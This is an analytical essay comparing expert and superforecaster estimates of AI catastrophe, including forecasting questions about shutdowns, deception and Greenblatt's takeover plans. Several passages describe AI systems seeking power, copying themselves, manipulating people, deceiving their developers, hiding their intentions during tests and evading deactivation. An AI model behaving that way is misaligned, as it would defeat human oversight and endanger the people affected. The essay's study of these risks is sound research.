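Seven superforecasters answered this question, and their average was 6%. Like Carlsmith's estimate for High-Impact Failures, this figure covers several conditions at once, so it doesn't show how likely they thought a failed response would be after a disaster.

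Still, 6% is about 24 times the superforecasters' average estimate for extinction. Unless one or two high answers account for the 6%, these sceptics did not rely entirely on people learning from disasters, because they thought humanity could suffer a terrible accident, respond badly and survive.

The relative risk of 23 is much less reliable, because one respondent accounts for the question's high score. One person also could not consistently hold both average forecasts, since someone who gives the event a 6% chance cannot have a relative risk above about 17. If the other six respondents had a relative risk of 1, the seventh must have had one of about 156, which is possible only if that person gave the event less than a 0.7% chance.

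McCaslin and colleagues described a similar outlier for the last event in the table, in which AI systems exclude large numbers of people from ordinary life, for example by preventing at least 5% of a democracy's adults from voting in a national election. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but would raise their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a relative risk of 100. The other seven averaged about 1, so the average for all eight was 13. The interviewee who suggested this event had also specified an insufficient response, but the final question does not include that condition.

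In the quick survey two months earlier, the outlier's answers to an identically worded question had made the event far less informative about extinction. Across all the superforecasters, probabilities from the quick and longer surveys were only moderately correlated, at 0.37 for questions ending in 2030 and 0.5 for later ones.

A follow-up survey in early 2024 asked seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four events: the million deaths with a failed response, the disabling of a power-seeking system, the exclusion of many people from ordinary life, and a finding by experts that small groups could soon afford to make extinction-level pathogens. If all four happened, the group's average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, a relative risk of 10.7.

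For this calculation the researchers averaged the probabilities before dividing, so one enormous ratio could no longer dominate. One forecaster's high starting estimate, which had risen from 1% to 4.2% since the main survey, still had a large influence. But the result fits the earlier answers. Even after four severe warnings, one of which includes a failed response, the sceptics as a group would give humanity about a 90% chance of avoiding extinction. The survey did not ask about the chance of keeping control, which they might put much lower.

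### Shutdowns and deception

The shutdown question is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems after it has sought power. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and the developers may act by choice or because a regulator forces them to. Power-seeking includes acquiring a large amount of computing power, opening a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, manipulating people, interfering with weapons, hacking, and self-copying, if the system does these things autonomously.

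Some of these incidents would be easy to handle, such as the one in Carlsmith's Bitcoin wallet example. The attempt to disable the system also doesn't have to succeed, and the developers could release a retrained version soon afterwards. So the averages of 38% and 54% are weak evidence of whether people could stop a system that had already spread.

The superforecasters' 62% chance that the answer is "no" includes cases where AI systems never seek power, or do so without anyone noticing, as well as cases where developers ignore a warning. To measure trust in developers, researchers would need to ask how likely a shutdown is if developers have already caught a system seeking power.

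A shutdown would be bad news because an AI system had sought power, and good news because its developers had acted. It would raise the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 2.4 and the experts' by a factor of 1.4, so both groups seem to have given the bad news more weight. If no such shutdown had happened by 2050, the experts' estimate would fall to about 0.6 times its current level. They apparently took the absence of shutdowns as a sign that systems had behaved well rather than that developers had let misbehaviour pass.

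The deception question covers the period up to 2030, and any of three events would make the answer "yes". The first is an investigation finding that a system from one of the three leading AI companies deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or the people deploying it. The second is a system from one of those companies causing at least $10,000 of damage while, in the view of an expert panel, hiding its plans. The third is a leading company reporting that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even if the system did no harm and nobody changed anything as a result.

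The experts thought this kind of warning about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, at 66% against 32%. It would change the experts' minds less, partly because they already expected it. Roughly, based on multiplying the group averages, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.25% to 0.8% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 18.5%. The warning would bring the two groups slightly closer, but the experts' estimate would still be more than 20 times as high. That disagreement could delay a response if governments wait for specialists to agree.

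### Political attention

The usual pattern is reversed on the question about high spending and limited political attention. The superforecasters gave the event a 38% chance and the experts 19%, but the superforecasters' average relative risk was only 1.3, compared with 4.2 for the experts.

The question covers the three years after total spending on computing power for machine learning reaches $1 trillion in 2022 dollars. People who led Open Philanthropy in 2022 would nominate a panel of experts, more than half of whom must strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that most systems built to be economically useful would be dangerous. There must also be no year in which the US Congress mentions AI safety or alignment about as often as it mentioned Covid and pandemics in 2021.

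That is a very high bar for political attention. Congress could hold many hearings and pass a major law without talking about AI safety as much as it talked about Covid during the pandemic. The question also leaves out other governments. A forecaster could therefore think the event is likely without expecting politicians to ignore the problem.

The panel might also explain part of the difference. Open Philanthropy has funded a lot of work on AI risk, so sceptics may have expected its former leaders to nominate worried people whatever the evidence. They would then see the panel's agreement as weak evidence. Someone who trusts the panel would take its verdict as strong evidence that alignment is hard, and this alone could raise their estimate of the risk of extinction. The survey did not separate the difficulty of alignment from the lack of attention, so the relative risk of 4.2 covers both.

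Only five experts answered, and one of them could account for much of that 4.2. Four relative risks of 1 and one of 17, for example, would give the same average. There is some sign of such unevenness in the experts' scores for how informative the question would be. Their average score was among the highest in the survey, but the question was only about average when the researchers compared it with the others each expert had answered.

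Even with these doubts, the superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that sceptics simply trust politicians to heed warnings. They gave a substantial chance to a future in which a panel of experts calls most useful AI systems dangerous and Congress pays less attention than it did to Covid. But they didn't expect that future to be much more dangerous than the average one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this may be because sceptics tend to see alignment as a technical problem like others that people have solved, and expect workable solutions to appear when needed. On that view, developers could fix the problem without much help from politicians.

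### Forecasts outside the study

Public forecasting platforms have few questions on these issues. McCaslin and colleagues compared their own questions with 265 others about AI, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Only one of the 265 was about how developers regard work on alignment, and two were about AI systems that seek power or deceive people. Most of the rest were about how quickly AI would advance or about its social, political and economic effects.

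One popular platform question does concern a possible government response, asking whether any federal, state or local authority in the United States will legally limit the computing power available to companies or other users before 2050. The researchers asked seven superforecasters about it and calculated that learning the answer could be expected to remove an average of 0.13% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 6.3% for the question about a million deaths. The superforecasters may have doubted that limits on computing power would make much difference, or they may have been nearly certain of the answer.

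Larger surveys of experts have mostly focused on AI's progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The first three rounds covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. The main findings concern the speed and size of these changes, and none gives the chance that developers or governments would act on a warning.

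Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters on this panel mostly agreed about AI progress, and that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little. The wide gap between experts and superforecasters in the conditional trees study may therefore come less from professional knowledge than from the choice of experts who were already worried. However, the two projects asked about different things, and people can agree about the pace of AI progress but disagree about its dangers.

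### How much political will would help, and how likely it is

A different approach is to assume a certain level of effort and ask how much risk would remain. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did this for five levels of political will, estimating the chance that AI systems take over in each case. The plans differ mainly in how much time and effort people can devote to safety:

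- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of extensive safety work.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years for it.
- **Plan C:** a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months over its rivals.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support from the rest of the organisation.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

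Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If he is right, the outcome depends heavily on what people choose to do. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, by contrast, barely changed when they imagined limited political attention. But the comparison is loose, because takeover need not mean extinction, and because Plan E, with no dedicated effort at all, is far worse than the superforecasters' scenario, in which Congress talks about AI less than it talked about Covid.

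These figures measure how much a response would help if people made one, not how likely they are to make one. They also don't depend on whether a warning prompts the response. Governments might cooperate because of a frightening accident or public pressure, or because they had accepted the arguments in advance.

*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a strong response in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. It presents this as what its authors think governments should do, not as a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview about the scenario in August 2026, the authors gave a 5–20% chance that this plan or something like it would happen.

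Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted the plan. Combining the two estimates gives a 4–17% chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo was one of the most pessimistic reviewers of Carlsmith's report, giving Disempowerment a 95% chance. His new figures are more specific about what an adequate response would require, but they come from someone who has long expected people to respond badly.

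The 5–20% range leaves an 80–95% chance that governments do less than the plan requires. That figure includes weaker responses, such as Greenblatt's Plans B and C, so it is not the chance that governments ignore warnings. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and he discussed why on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

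## How wide the spread is and where it comes from

Of the groups covered so far, only the invited reviewers and the Good Judgment superforecasters answered the same questions about both steps. Multiplying each person's two answers gives a median joint probability of about 30% among the reviewers and about 1.6% among the superforecasters. Multiplying narrows some disagreements between individuals, because people with similar overall views are optimistic about different steps, but it widens the gap between the two groups.

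### Multiplying the two steps

Kokotajlo's joint probability for the two steps is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%. Like Carlsmith's 26%, this figure is conditional on the first three premises being true.

| Reviewer | Deployment × failed correction | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% × 95% | 86% |
| Lifland | 90% × 80% | 72% |
| Wallace | 95% × 75% | 71% |
| Nanda | 63% × 64% | 40% |
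| Levinstein | 80% × 50% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 40% × 50% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 50% × 30% | 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% × 20% | 13% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% × 90% | 9% |
| Thorstad | 30% × 0.5% | 0.15% |

Two of the twelve reviewers are missing. Anonymous 2 gave limits instead of exact numbers, and Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave quick guesses for the separate steps. Including their rough answers would add one joint probability of 90% and one below 1%, and leave the median at 30%.

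The joint figures include all 21 superforecasters. Non-expert 8 gave only an upper limit for Disempowerment, but that limit keeps the product below 0.025%, near the bottom of the ranking. Without this forecaster, the superforecasters' median would be 3.3% instead of 1.6%.

| Step and group | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, 10 reviewers | 64% | 40–90% | 10–95% |
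| Deployment, 21 superforecasters | 30% | 4–50% | 0.001–100% |
| Failed correction, 10 reviewers | 57% | 30–80% | 0.5–95% |
| Failed correction, 20 superforecasters | 13.5% | 1–30% | 0–70% |
| Both steps, 10 reviewers | 30% | 13–71% | 0.15–86% |
| Both steps, 21 superforecasters | 1.6% | 0.03–10% | 0–21% |

The middle half of the answers lies between the quartiles, calculated here as the medians of the lower and upper halves. Under another common definition, the superforecasters' lower quartile for deployment is 5% rather than 4%.

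Which group disagreed more depends on whether spread is measured as a difference or a ratio. For the two steps together, the middle half of the reviewers' forecasts spans 58 percentage points, and the middle half of the superforecasters' spans 10. But the reviewers' upper quartile is about five times their lower one, while the superforecasters' is more than 300 times theirs. Most superforecasters thought the combination was unlikely, but some put it at one in ten and others at one in several thousand.

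### Optimism in different steps

Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner gave similar joint probabilities, 9% and 13%, but differed sharply on the two estimates behind them. Aschenbrenner thought great damage from deployed systems was 6.5 times as likely as Anonymous 1 did, while Anonymous 1 thought failed correction was 4.5 times as likely as Aschenbrenner did. Anonymous 1 expected early warnings to prevent the damage, and Aschenbrenner expected people and rival systems to contain it.

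If this were the usual pattern, people with high answers on one step would tend to have low answers on the other. A rank correlation can test this. It is 1 if two sets of answers put people in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Among the ten reviewers it is 0.37, and without Anonymous 1 it rises to 0.76. So most reviewers who worried about deployment also worried about correction, and multiplying their answers for the two steps spreads their forecasts further apart. Among the 20 superforecasters who gave numbers for both steps, the correlation is only about 0.1.

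### The gap between the groups

The reviewers' median is about twice the superforecasters' for deployment, four times as high for failed correction and 19 times as high for the joint probability, or nine times without non-expert 8. Comparing random pairs of forecasters depends less on the exact middle of each list. A randomly chosen reviewer would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen superforecaster 79% of the time for deployment, 84% for failed correction and 87% for the joint probability, counting ties as half.

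The groups still overlap. Five reviewers have joint probabilities within the superforecasters' range, and the other five are above its maximum of 21%.

The groups may also have divided their doubts differently between Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Multiplying Alignment Difficulty by the two steps removes the effect of that choice. The medians are then about 16% for the reviewers and 0.6% for the superforecasters, a gap at least as wide as before, so that choice doesn't explain why the superforecasters were so much more optimistic.

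### Different readings of the questions

Carlsmith warned that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He thought a single person could avoid this problem by keeping to one interpretation, and that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment was less ambiguous than the separate premises. More exact wording would make disagreements easier to understand, but he noted that it could also exclude scenarios that ought to count.

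Soares, for example, estimated probabilities for his own category of AI systems worth worrying about, rather than for APS systems as Carlsmith defined them. His category was, roughly, systems that could reason long and deeply enough to find extremely dangerous technologies. He acknowledged that this substitution might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith. The systems in his category are more frightening, so a higher estimate of the damage they would do follows partly from the definition. He also remarked that a trillion dollars was no longer a huge amount of damage and offered to use ten trillion.

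The reviewer Anonymous 2 thought it far less than 0.1% likely that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes in his summary of the reviews that this reviewer may have misread the question.

Nobody has measured how much of the spread comes from wording. Researchers could measure it by giving the same people two versions of each premise and comparing the change in each person's answers with the differences between people. Some of the spread would probably remain even with perfect wording, since Carlsmith's own estimate for the whole argument moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

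### Who took part

Open Philanthropy chose its reviewers partly for their differing views, while Good Judgment chose people for their forecasting records. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether skilled forecasters are more optimistic because of their skill, because they spent less of their careers on AI risk, or because they belong to a different community.

Such differences can be large even within one community. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, Bates put reworded versions of Carlsmith's premises to 42 people who follow the debate about AI risk. On the question closest to Disempowerment, the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert gave an average of 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents. If all 42 answered that question, the other 28 averaged about 48%.

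Bates attributed the experts' greater worry to selection, since people who find AI alarming have more reason to become experts on it. That is plausible, though the survey cannot rule out that learning about AI made them more worried. But expertise does not seem to raise estimates in every group, since Good Judgment's AI experts and its other superforecasters gave similar answers about correction. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would need to give the same form to a random sample of people in some profession.

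### Outliers and averages

A few people determine the full ranges. The highest reviewer's joint probability is 570 times the lowest, which is Thorstad's 0.15%. Without him, the ratio would be less than ten. With only ten reviewers, even the median depends on who is included, and it would rise from 30% to 40% if he were left out.

One of the superforecasters, AI expert 2, gave a 0% chance of Disempowerment, so the ratio of the highest forecast to the lowest is undefined. Bates had the same problem and replaced every 0% with 1% and every 100% with 99%, assuming that respondents meant "almost certain". Bates admitted that an answer of 99.9% then counts as more confident than one of 100%.

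The gap between the groups also depends on the type of average. The mean joint probability is 37% for the reviewers and 5.6% for the superforecasters, a ratio of less than seven instead of 19. The superforecasters' mean is higher than their median because the few answers around 20% raise it much more than the many tiny ones can lower it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and then takes a root, gives tiny answers much more influence. For the superforecasters it would be zero, because one person answered 0%.

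The choice of average mattered in a dispute over Bates's results. Bates reported a headline risk of 1.6%, using the geometric mean of the odds. In the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an employee of the FTX Foundation argued that anyone placing a bet should use the ordinary mean, which came to 9.65% for the same forecasts. Bates replied that neither average could replace the full distribution. For the two steps, the median reasonably describes a typical participant's forecast, but it isn't necessarily the best estimate of the risk.

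### The multi-stage objection

Soares objected that splitting an argument into many steps makes the total probability too low, a danger Carlsmith had acknowledged in his report. When people estimate the probability of each premise, they may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, or they may avoid very high probabilities. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two to his 5% total.

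Forecasters can underestimate a joint probability if they forget an earlier premise. Suppose a forecaster thinks society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. Trillion-dollar damage and failed correction each have a 20% chance if society is competent and an 80% chance if it is incompetent. Overall, each is 50% likely. But the damage would be strong evidence of incompetence and would raise the chance of failed correction to 68%, so the joint probability is 50% × 68%, or 34%. A forecaster who ignores the damage when estimating the chance of failed correction will multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

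Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related argument about a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which several layers protect humanity from catastrophe. Grossi argues that if a forecaster has no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

Carlsmith replied that using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong. A bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. He tried a version with only three premises and also worded the argument in terms of things going well.

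The positive wording did not satisfy Soares. In Carlsmith's version, humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of several things goes right, so moderate probabilities still produce a high chance of survival. Six steps at 50% each would give a 63 in 64 chance. Soares suggested an argument in which survival needs several things at once: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He used the numbers only to illustrate that the result depends heavily on whether it is survival or catastrophe that requires every condition to be met.

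Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He used Donald Trump's chance of winning a presidential nomination to illustrate a common cause that deserves its own premise. If that chance depended mainly on whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, forecasters should directly estimate the probability that he was, while allowing that he might win even if he wasn't.

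The objection may well explain why some estimates are too low, but it explains the gap between the groups less well. Both groups answered almost the same form, so its structure would have to affect the superforecasters much more strongly. The superforecasters were also willing to give extreme probabilities. On the two steps, 14 of their 42 answers were below 5% or above 95%, compared with one of the reviewers' 20. However, 13 of those 14 were below 5%, so the superforecasters may still have been reluctant to give very high probabilities.

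Poor conditioning could explain part of the gap. Suppose every superforecaster answered the question about Disempowerment without assuming the trillion-dollar damage. Disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument requires such damage, so their answers would already be joint probabilities, and multiplying them by the deployment estimate would count the same doubt twice. Using those answers directly, capped at each person's own deployment estimate, raises the median from 1.6% to 5%, still far below the reviewers' 30%. If some superforecasters also forgot to assume the first three premises, as AI expert 9 may have done, the correction would be larger.

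Bates's survey allows a rough test of the objection because respondents estimated the overall risk both directly and step by step. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. The direct figure is higher, as Soares would predict, but the difference is small and, as with the superforecasters' medians, could arise even if every respondent's estimates were consistent.

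### Why the other studies cannot be added

Bates's survey comes closest to asking the same questions, but its answers don't belong in the table. In place of High-Impact Failures, Bates asked whether an AGI would receive inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage. The average answer was 85%, but a system can have that power without causing $1 trillion of damage. The survey also had no 2070 deadline and added a premise about whether people would deliberately give AGI catastrophic tasks. Bates found that respondents understood "alignment" differently and that only some of them took other existential risks into account. The essay reports only averages, so readers cannot calculate each person's joint probability.

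The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters only for total risks. So did a later Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 forecasters, some sceptical about AI risk and others concerned, debated the subject at length. The institute also wanted the debate to identify the questions most likely to change each side's mind. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' most important questions included whether AI systems would visibly seek power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment. These rankings show which events people would find informative, but not how likely it is that anyone deploys a dangerous system or fails to stop it.

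The questions in *Conditional Trees* come closer to the two steps but use different events and deadlines. For example, the superforecasters gave a 6% probability that a million deaths and then a failed response would both occur by 2050. The joint probabilities in the table are conditional on APS systems existing and alignment being hard, but the 6% is not. Converting between them would require each person's probability for those conditions, which the study did not collect.

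## Whether the stated reasons are evidence or intuition

A forecaster who answers 65% may be summarising a large body of evidence or reporting a feeling, and the number looks the same either way. Four tests help to tell the difference. An estimate rests on evidence to the extent that the forecaster:

- cites data or precedents
- explains how these lead to the number
- gives a compatible number when the question comes in another form
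- changes the number when relevant facts change, and leaves it alone when they don't

A car insurer's estimate that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident next year can pass all four. The insurer has records of similar drivers, and 5% of them had accidents. It would give an estimate of about 0.4% for a single month, and would raise its estimates if accidents increased. An estimate that passes may still be inaccurate, since the records may describe drivers unlike this one, and a guess that doesn't pass can be right by luck.

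### How the estimates do on the tests

Carlsmith and several of his reviewers cite precedents, including climate policy, nuclear power, the response to Covid-19 and other cases in which people heeded or ignored a warning. The tournament teams that expected governments to restrain AI cited no such case in the passages that the Forecasting Research Institute quoted.

Forecasters much more rarely explain how their cases lead to their number. Aschenbrenner, who put Disempowerment at 20%, reasoned from China and Amazon to what he called his "prior" on misaligned agents, meaning his starting belief. He expected other AI systems to give humans ample "firepower" against a misaligned one. Carlsmith replied that he wasn't sure where this confidence came from, and he said the same about the claim that people could easily set one AI system to fight another. Carlsmith's own 40% is open to the same question,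 because he didn't calculate it from his cases either.

Suppose a forecaster found 20 cases in which an organisation received a serious warning about a product, and in 12 of them it released the product anyway. A reasonable first estimate for deployment despite a warning would be 60%, which the forecaster could then argue for adjusting because AI is different. But if only eight of the cases required a regulator's approval, and two of those ended in release, a forecaster who thought these eight the better comparison would start from 25%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the kind of calculation the explanations leave out. Its result would still depend heavily on which cases the forecaster chose.

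Many forecasters gave incompatible answers when the question changed form. Five of Good Judgment's superforecasters stated totals that differed from the product of their own answers, and the public's median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 when survey respondents saw examples and answered in odds. In the *Conditional Trees* study, superforecasters' answers two months apart were only moderately correlated.

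Carlsmith more than doubled his overall estimate with little new evidence, so that change fails the last test. Some forecasters have at least named facts that would change their estimates. Aschenbrenner wrote that research on sudden take-off and on coordinated deception could substantially change his. In the institute's later debate among 22 sceptical and concerned forecasters, the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics' estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1% if that happened. Only the sceptics' later answers could confirm this prediction about their own views.

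### What the reasons consist of

The table sorts the main reasons that Carlsmith and his reviewers gave for their estimates.

| Kind of reason | Deployment | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulated organisms that evolved to pass a test by behaving differently in it | None |
| Precedent | Climate change, drug companies' safety standards | Nuclear power after accidents, risky virus research after Covid-19 |
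| Analogy | Laboratory chimpanzees cleverer than humans | China and Amazon, held in check by others |
| Causal argument | Competition, many developers, deception during tests | Speed of take-off, rival AI systems, reliance on data centres |
| Bare judgement | Garfinkel's unexplained 50% | Carlsmith's view that $1 trillion of damage is very far from a total loss of power |

The forecasts rest mostly on causal arguments. One of them, which Garfinkel restated in his review, is that a misaligned system would hide its intentions during tests. If that is right, deployment becomes more likely, but a forecaster can't tell from the argument whether to go from 40% to 50% or to 90%.

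Precedents can indicate how large a probability is, but only if someone also counts the cases that turned out differently. The forecasters mostly chose single examples, and Soares and Aschenbrenner drew opposite lessons from the same pandemic.

Researchers could collect some of the missing data by counting how often makers of medicines, aircraft or chemicals released a product against safety advice, and how often they regained control after a serious failure. The results would apply imperfectly to AI, but forecasters could start from a known figure and state how they adjusted it, and critics could dispute both.

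### Why disagreement alone settles nothing

People can use the same evidence correctly and still disagree, so the wide range of estimates does not prove that they are guesses. Suppose two forecasters read about a botched product recall and agree that such an event is three times as likely in a society that is bad at correcting failures as in one that is good at it. The first forecaster began with a 10% probability that society is bad at it, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The second began at 50%, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Although neither made a mistake, they are now 50 percentage points apart instead of 40.

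Agreement between forecasters can also mislead. In the institute's debate, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in both population and wellbeing, the groups gave similar answers of 40% and 30%. Nobody has data from that far ahead, so this agreement can hardly rest on better evidence than the disagreement about 2100.

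The debate also didn't identify a fact that would settle the matter. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought they largely understood each other's arguments. They said how the answers to various questions about events before 2030 would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best of these questions could be expected to narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

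Karger found more support for two other explanations of the gap: the groups had different long-run expectations, and their worldviews differed on more than AI. One such difference might be whether a person thinks regulators generally respond well to problems. That belief affects both steps. It could come from the history of regulation or simply from temperament, and the debate did not establish which.

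### The argument that nobody has grounds for a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no adequate basis. The two computer scientists, then at Princeton University, objected to governments using such estimates, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine. They did not object to the estimates as research. They considered three ways to support a probability.

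An inductive estimate, like the insurer's, comes from past cases. Choosing these cases, called the "reference class", always takes some judgement. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for political events, such as a country leaving the eurozone. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a forecaster could not learn from any of these whether anyone would build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

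A deductive estimate comes from a model that people have good reason to trust. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. No comparable model exists for technology and politics. Some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that assumption much shakier than those behind the asteroid model, and it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

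That leaves subjective estimates, which they called "feelings dressed up as numbers". They pointed to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put extinction at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to tell apart from it on the published graph. They also read the teams' rationales and found no quantitative models of what would happen after powerful AI arrived, which is the period the two steps cover. One speculation they mentioned was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

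Later work supports their description of the method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, also found no standard way to calculate these probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of catastrophe into four components and picks illustrative values that reproduce totals given by well-known experts. The paper calls these values rough guesses. They are not evidence for the experts' totals because they were derived from them.

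The argument applies unevenly to the two steps. Companies and governments have often had to decide whether to release something dangerous, so deployment has a reference class, even if people dispute what belongs in it. The reference class for correction is poorer. It includes airlines grounding aircraft and governments closing nuclear reactors, but those machines could not hide, copy themselves or resist being switched off, as a misaligned AI might.

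### Whether a good record could replace an explanation

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's record shows almost nothing about skill with very rare events, so a good record alone doesn't justify trusting an unexplained forecast of one. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the true probabilities, and the other does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the truthful one had a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and with fewer forecasts, chance outweighs the small difference this makes to their scores.

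The figure of 100 million assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. A large forecasting platform could collect that many.

Rare events are also a smaller problem for the two steps than for extinction, because most of the answers were well above 1%. The greater obstacle is that both questions assume a world with misaligned APS systems, so nobody can yet score the answers.

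### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast's host called Narayanan and Kapoor's argument a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to an event that happens only once. But Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle. They objected that these particular estimates lacked support.

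An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus offered a more practical defence, arguing that policymakers rely on beliefs about the future anyway and that words such as "negligible" conceal what those beliefs are. The employee's best example was Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers published contradictory predictions, the platform's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. So a group's judgement can follow events without an agreed reference class. However, unlike the questions about the two steps, that question had a clear answer within three months.

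The employee also invented an example to show how numbers clarify a disagreement, but the numbers in it conflict. One person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. This supports the employee's case for using numbers, since nobody could have spotted the contradiction without them, but it also shows how easily people who work with probabilities produce conflicting ones.

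One reader argued in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would probably make things worse, as the essay claimed. The essay had promised a defense of that claim in a later essay.

Another comment raised a problem with the correction step. A forecaster can estimate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect one, then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no natural baseline like this, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Carlsmith partly solves this by giving failed correction its own probability, but a minister reading his 40% would still need to know how much of it depends on government action.

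### Skill that forecasters cannot put into words

The main defence of unexplained numbers is Carlsmith's point that forecasting skill may lie in weighing considerations. If he is right, requiring a full derivation would mean rejecting some accurate forecasts.

The research behind superforecasting gives this some support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Good Judgment Project found ordinary people could match or beat experts' accuracy in some fields, but that it did not examine the quality of their explanations. He also understood why policymakers hesitate to rely on a "black box number" from strangers online and find it easier to use an analyst's account of the mechanisms behind a decision.

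The strength of this defence depends on whether superforecasters' skill transfers to questions about misaligned AI. They learned from feedback on mostly short-term political questions. That experience may help them judge how governments and companies behave under pressure, which affects whether a misaligned AI would be deployed. It seems less useful for judging whether the AI would be stopped, because none of those questions involved an opponent more capable than the people trying to stop it.

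### The 2026 dispute over deferring to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. He said the main reasons to defer to people are that they have a good record in exactly the field concerned, belong to a group strongly selected for correct beliefs (such as mathematicians), consistently make sound arguments, or are honest and much more intelligent than the person deferring. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions. He said they had repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and the ones he had talked to knew little about AI. They tended to argue that new technologies rarely cause extinction, which he thought overlooked how unusual superintelligence would be. He acknowledged that he had not talked to many superforecasters.

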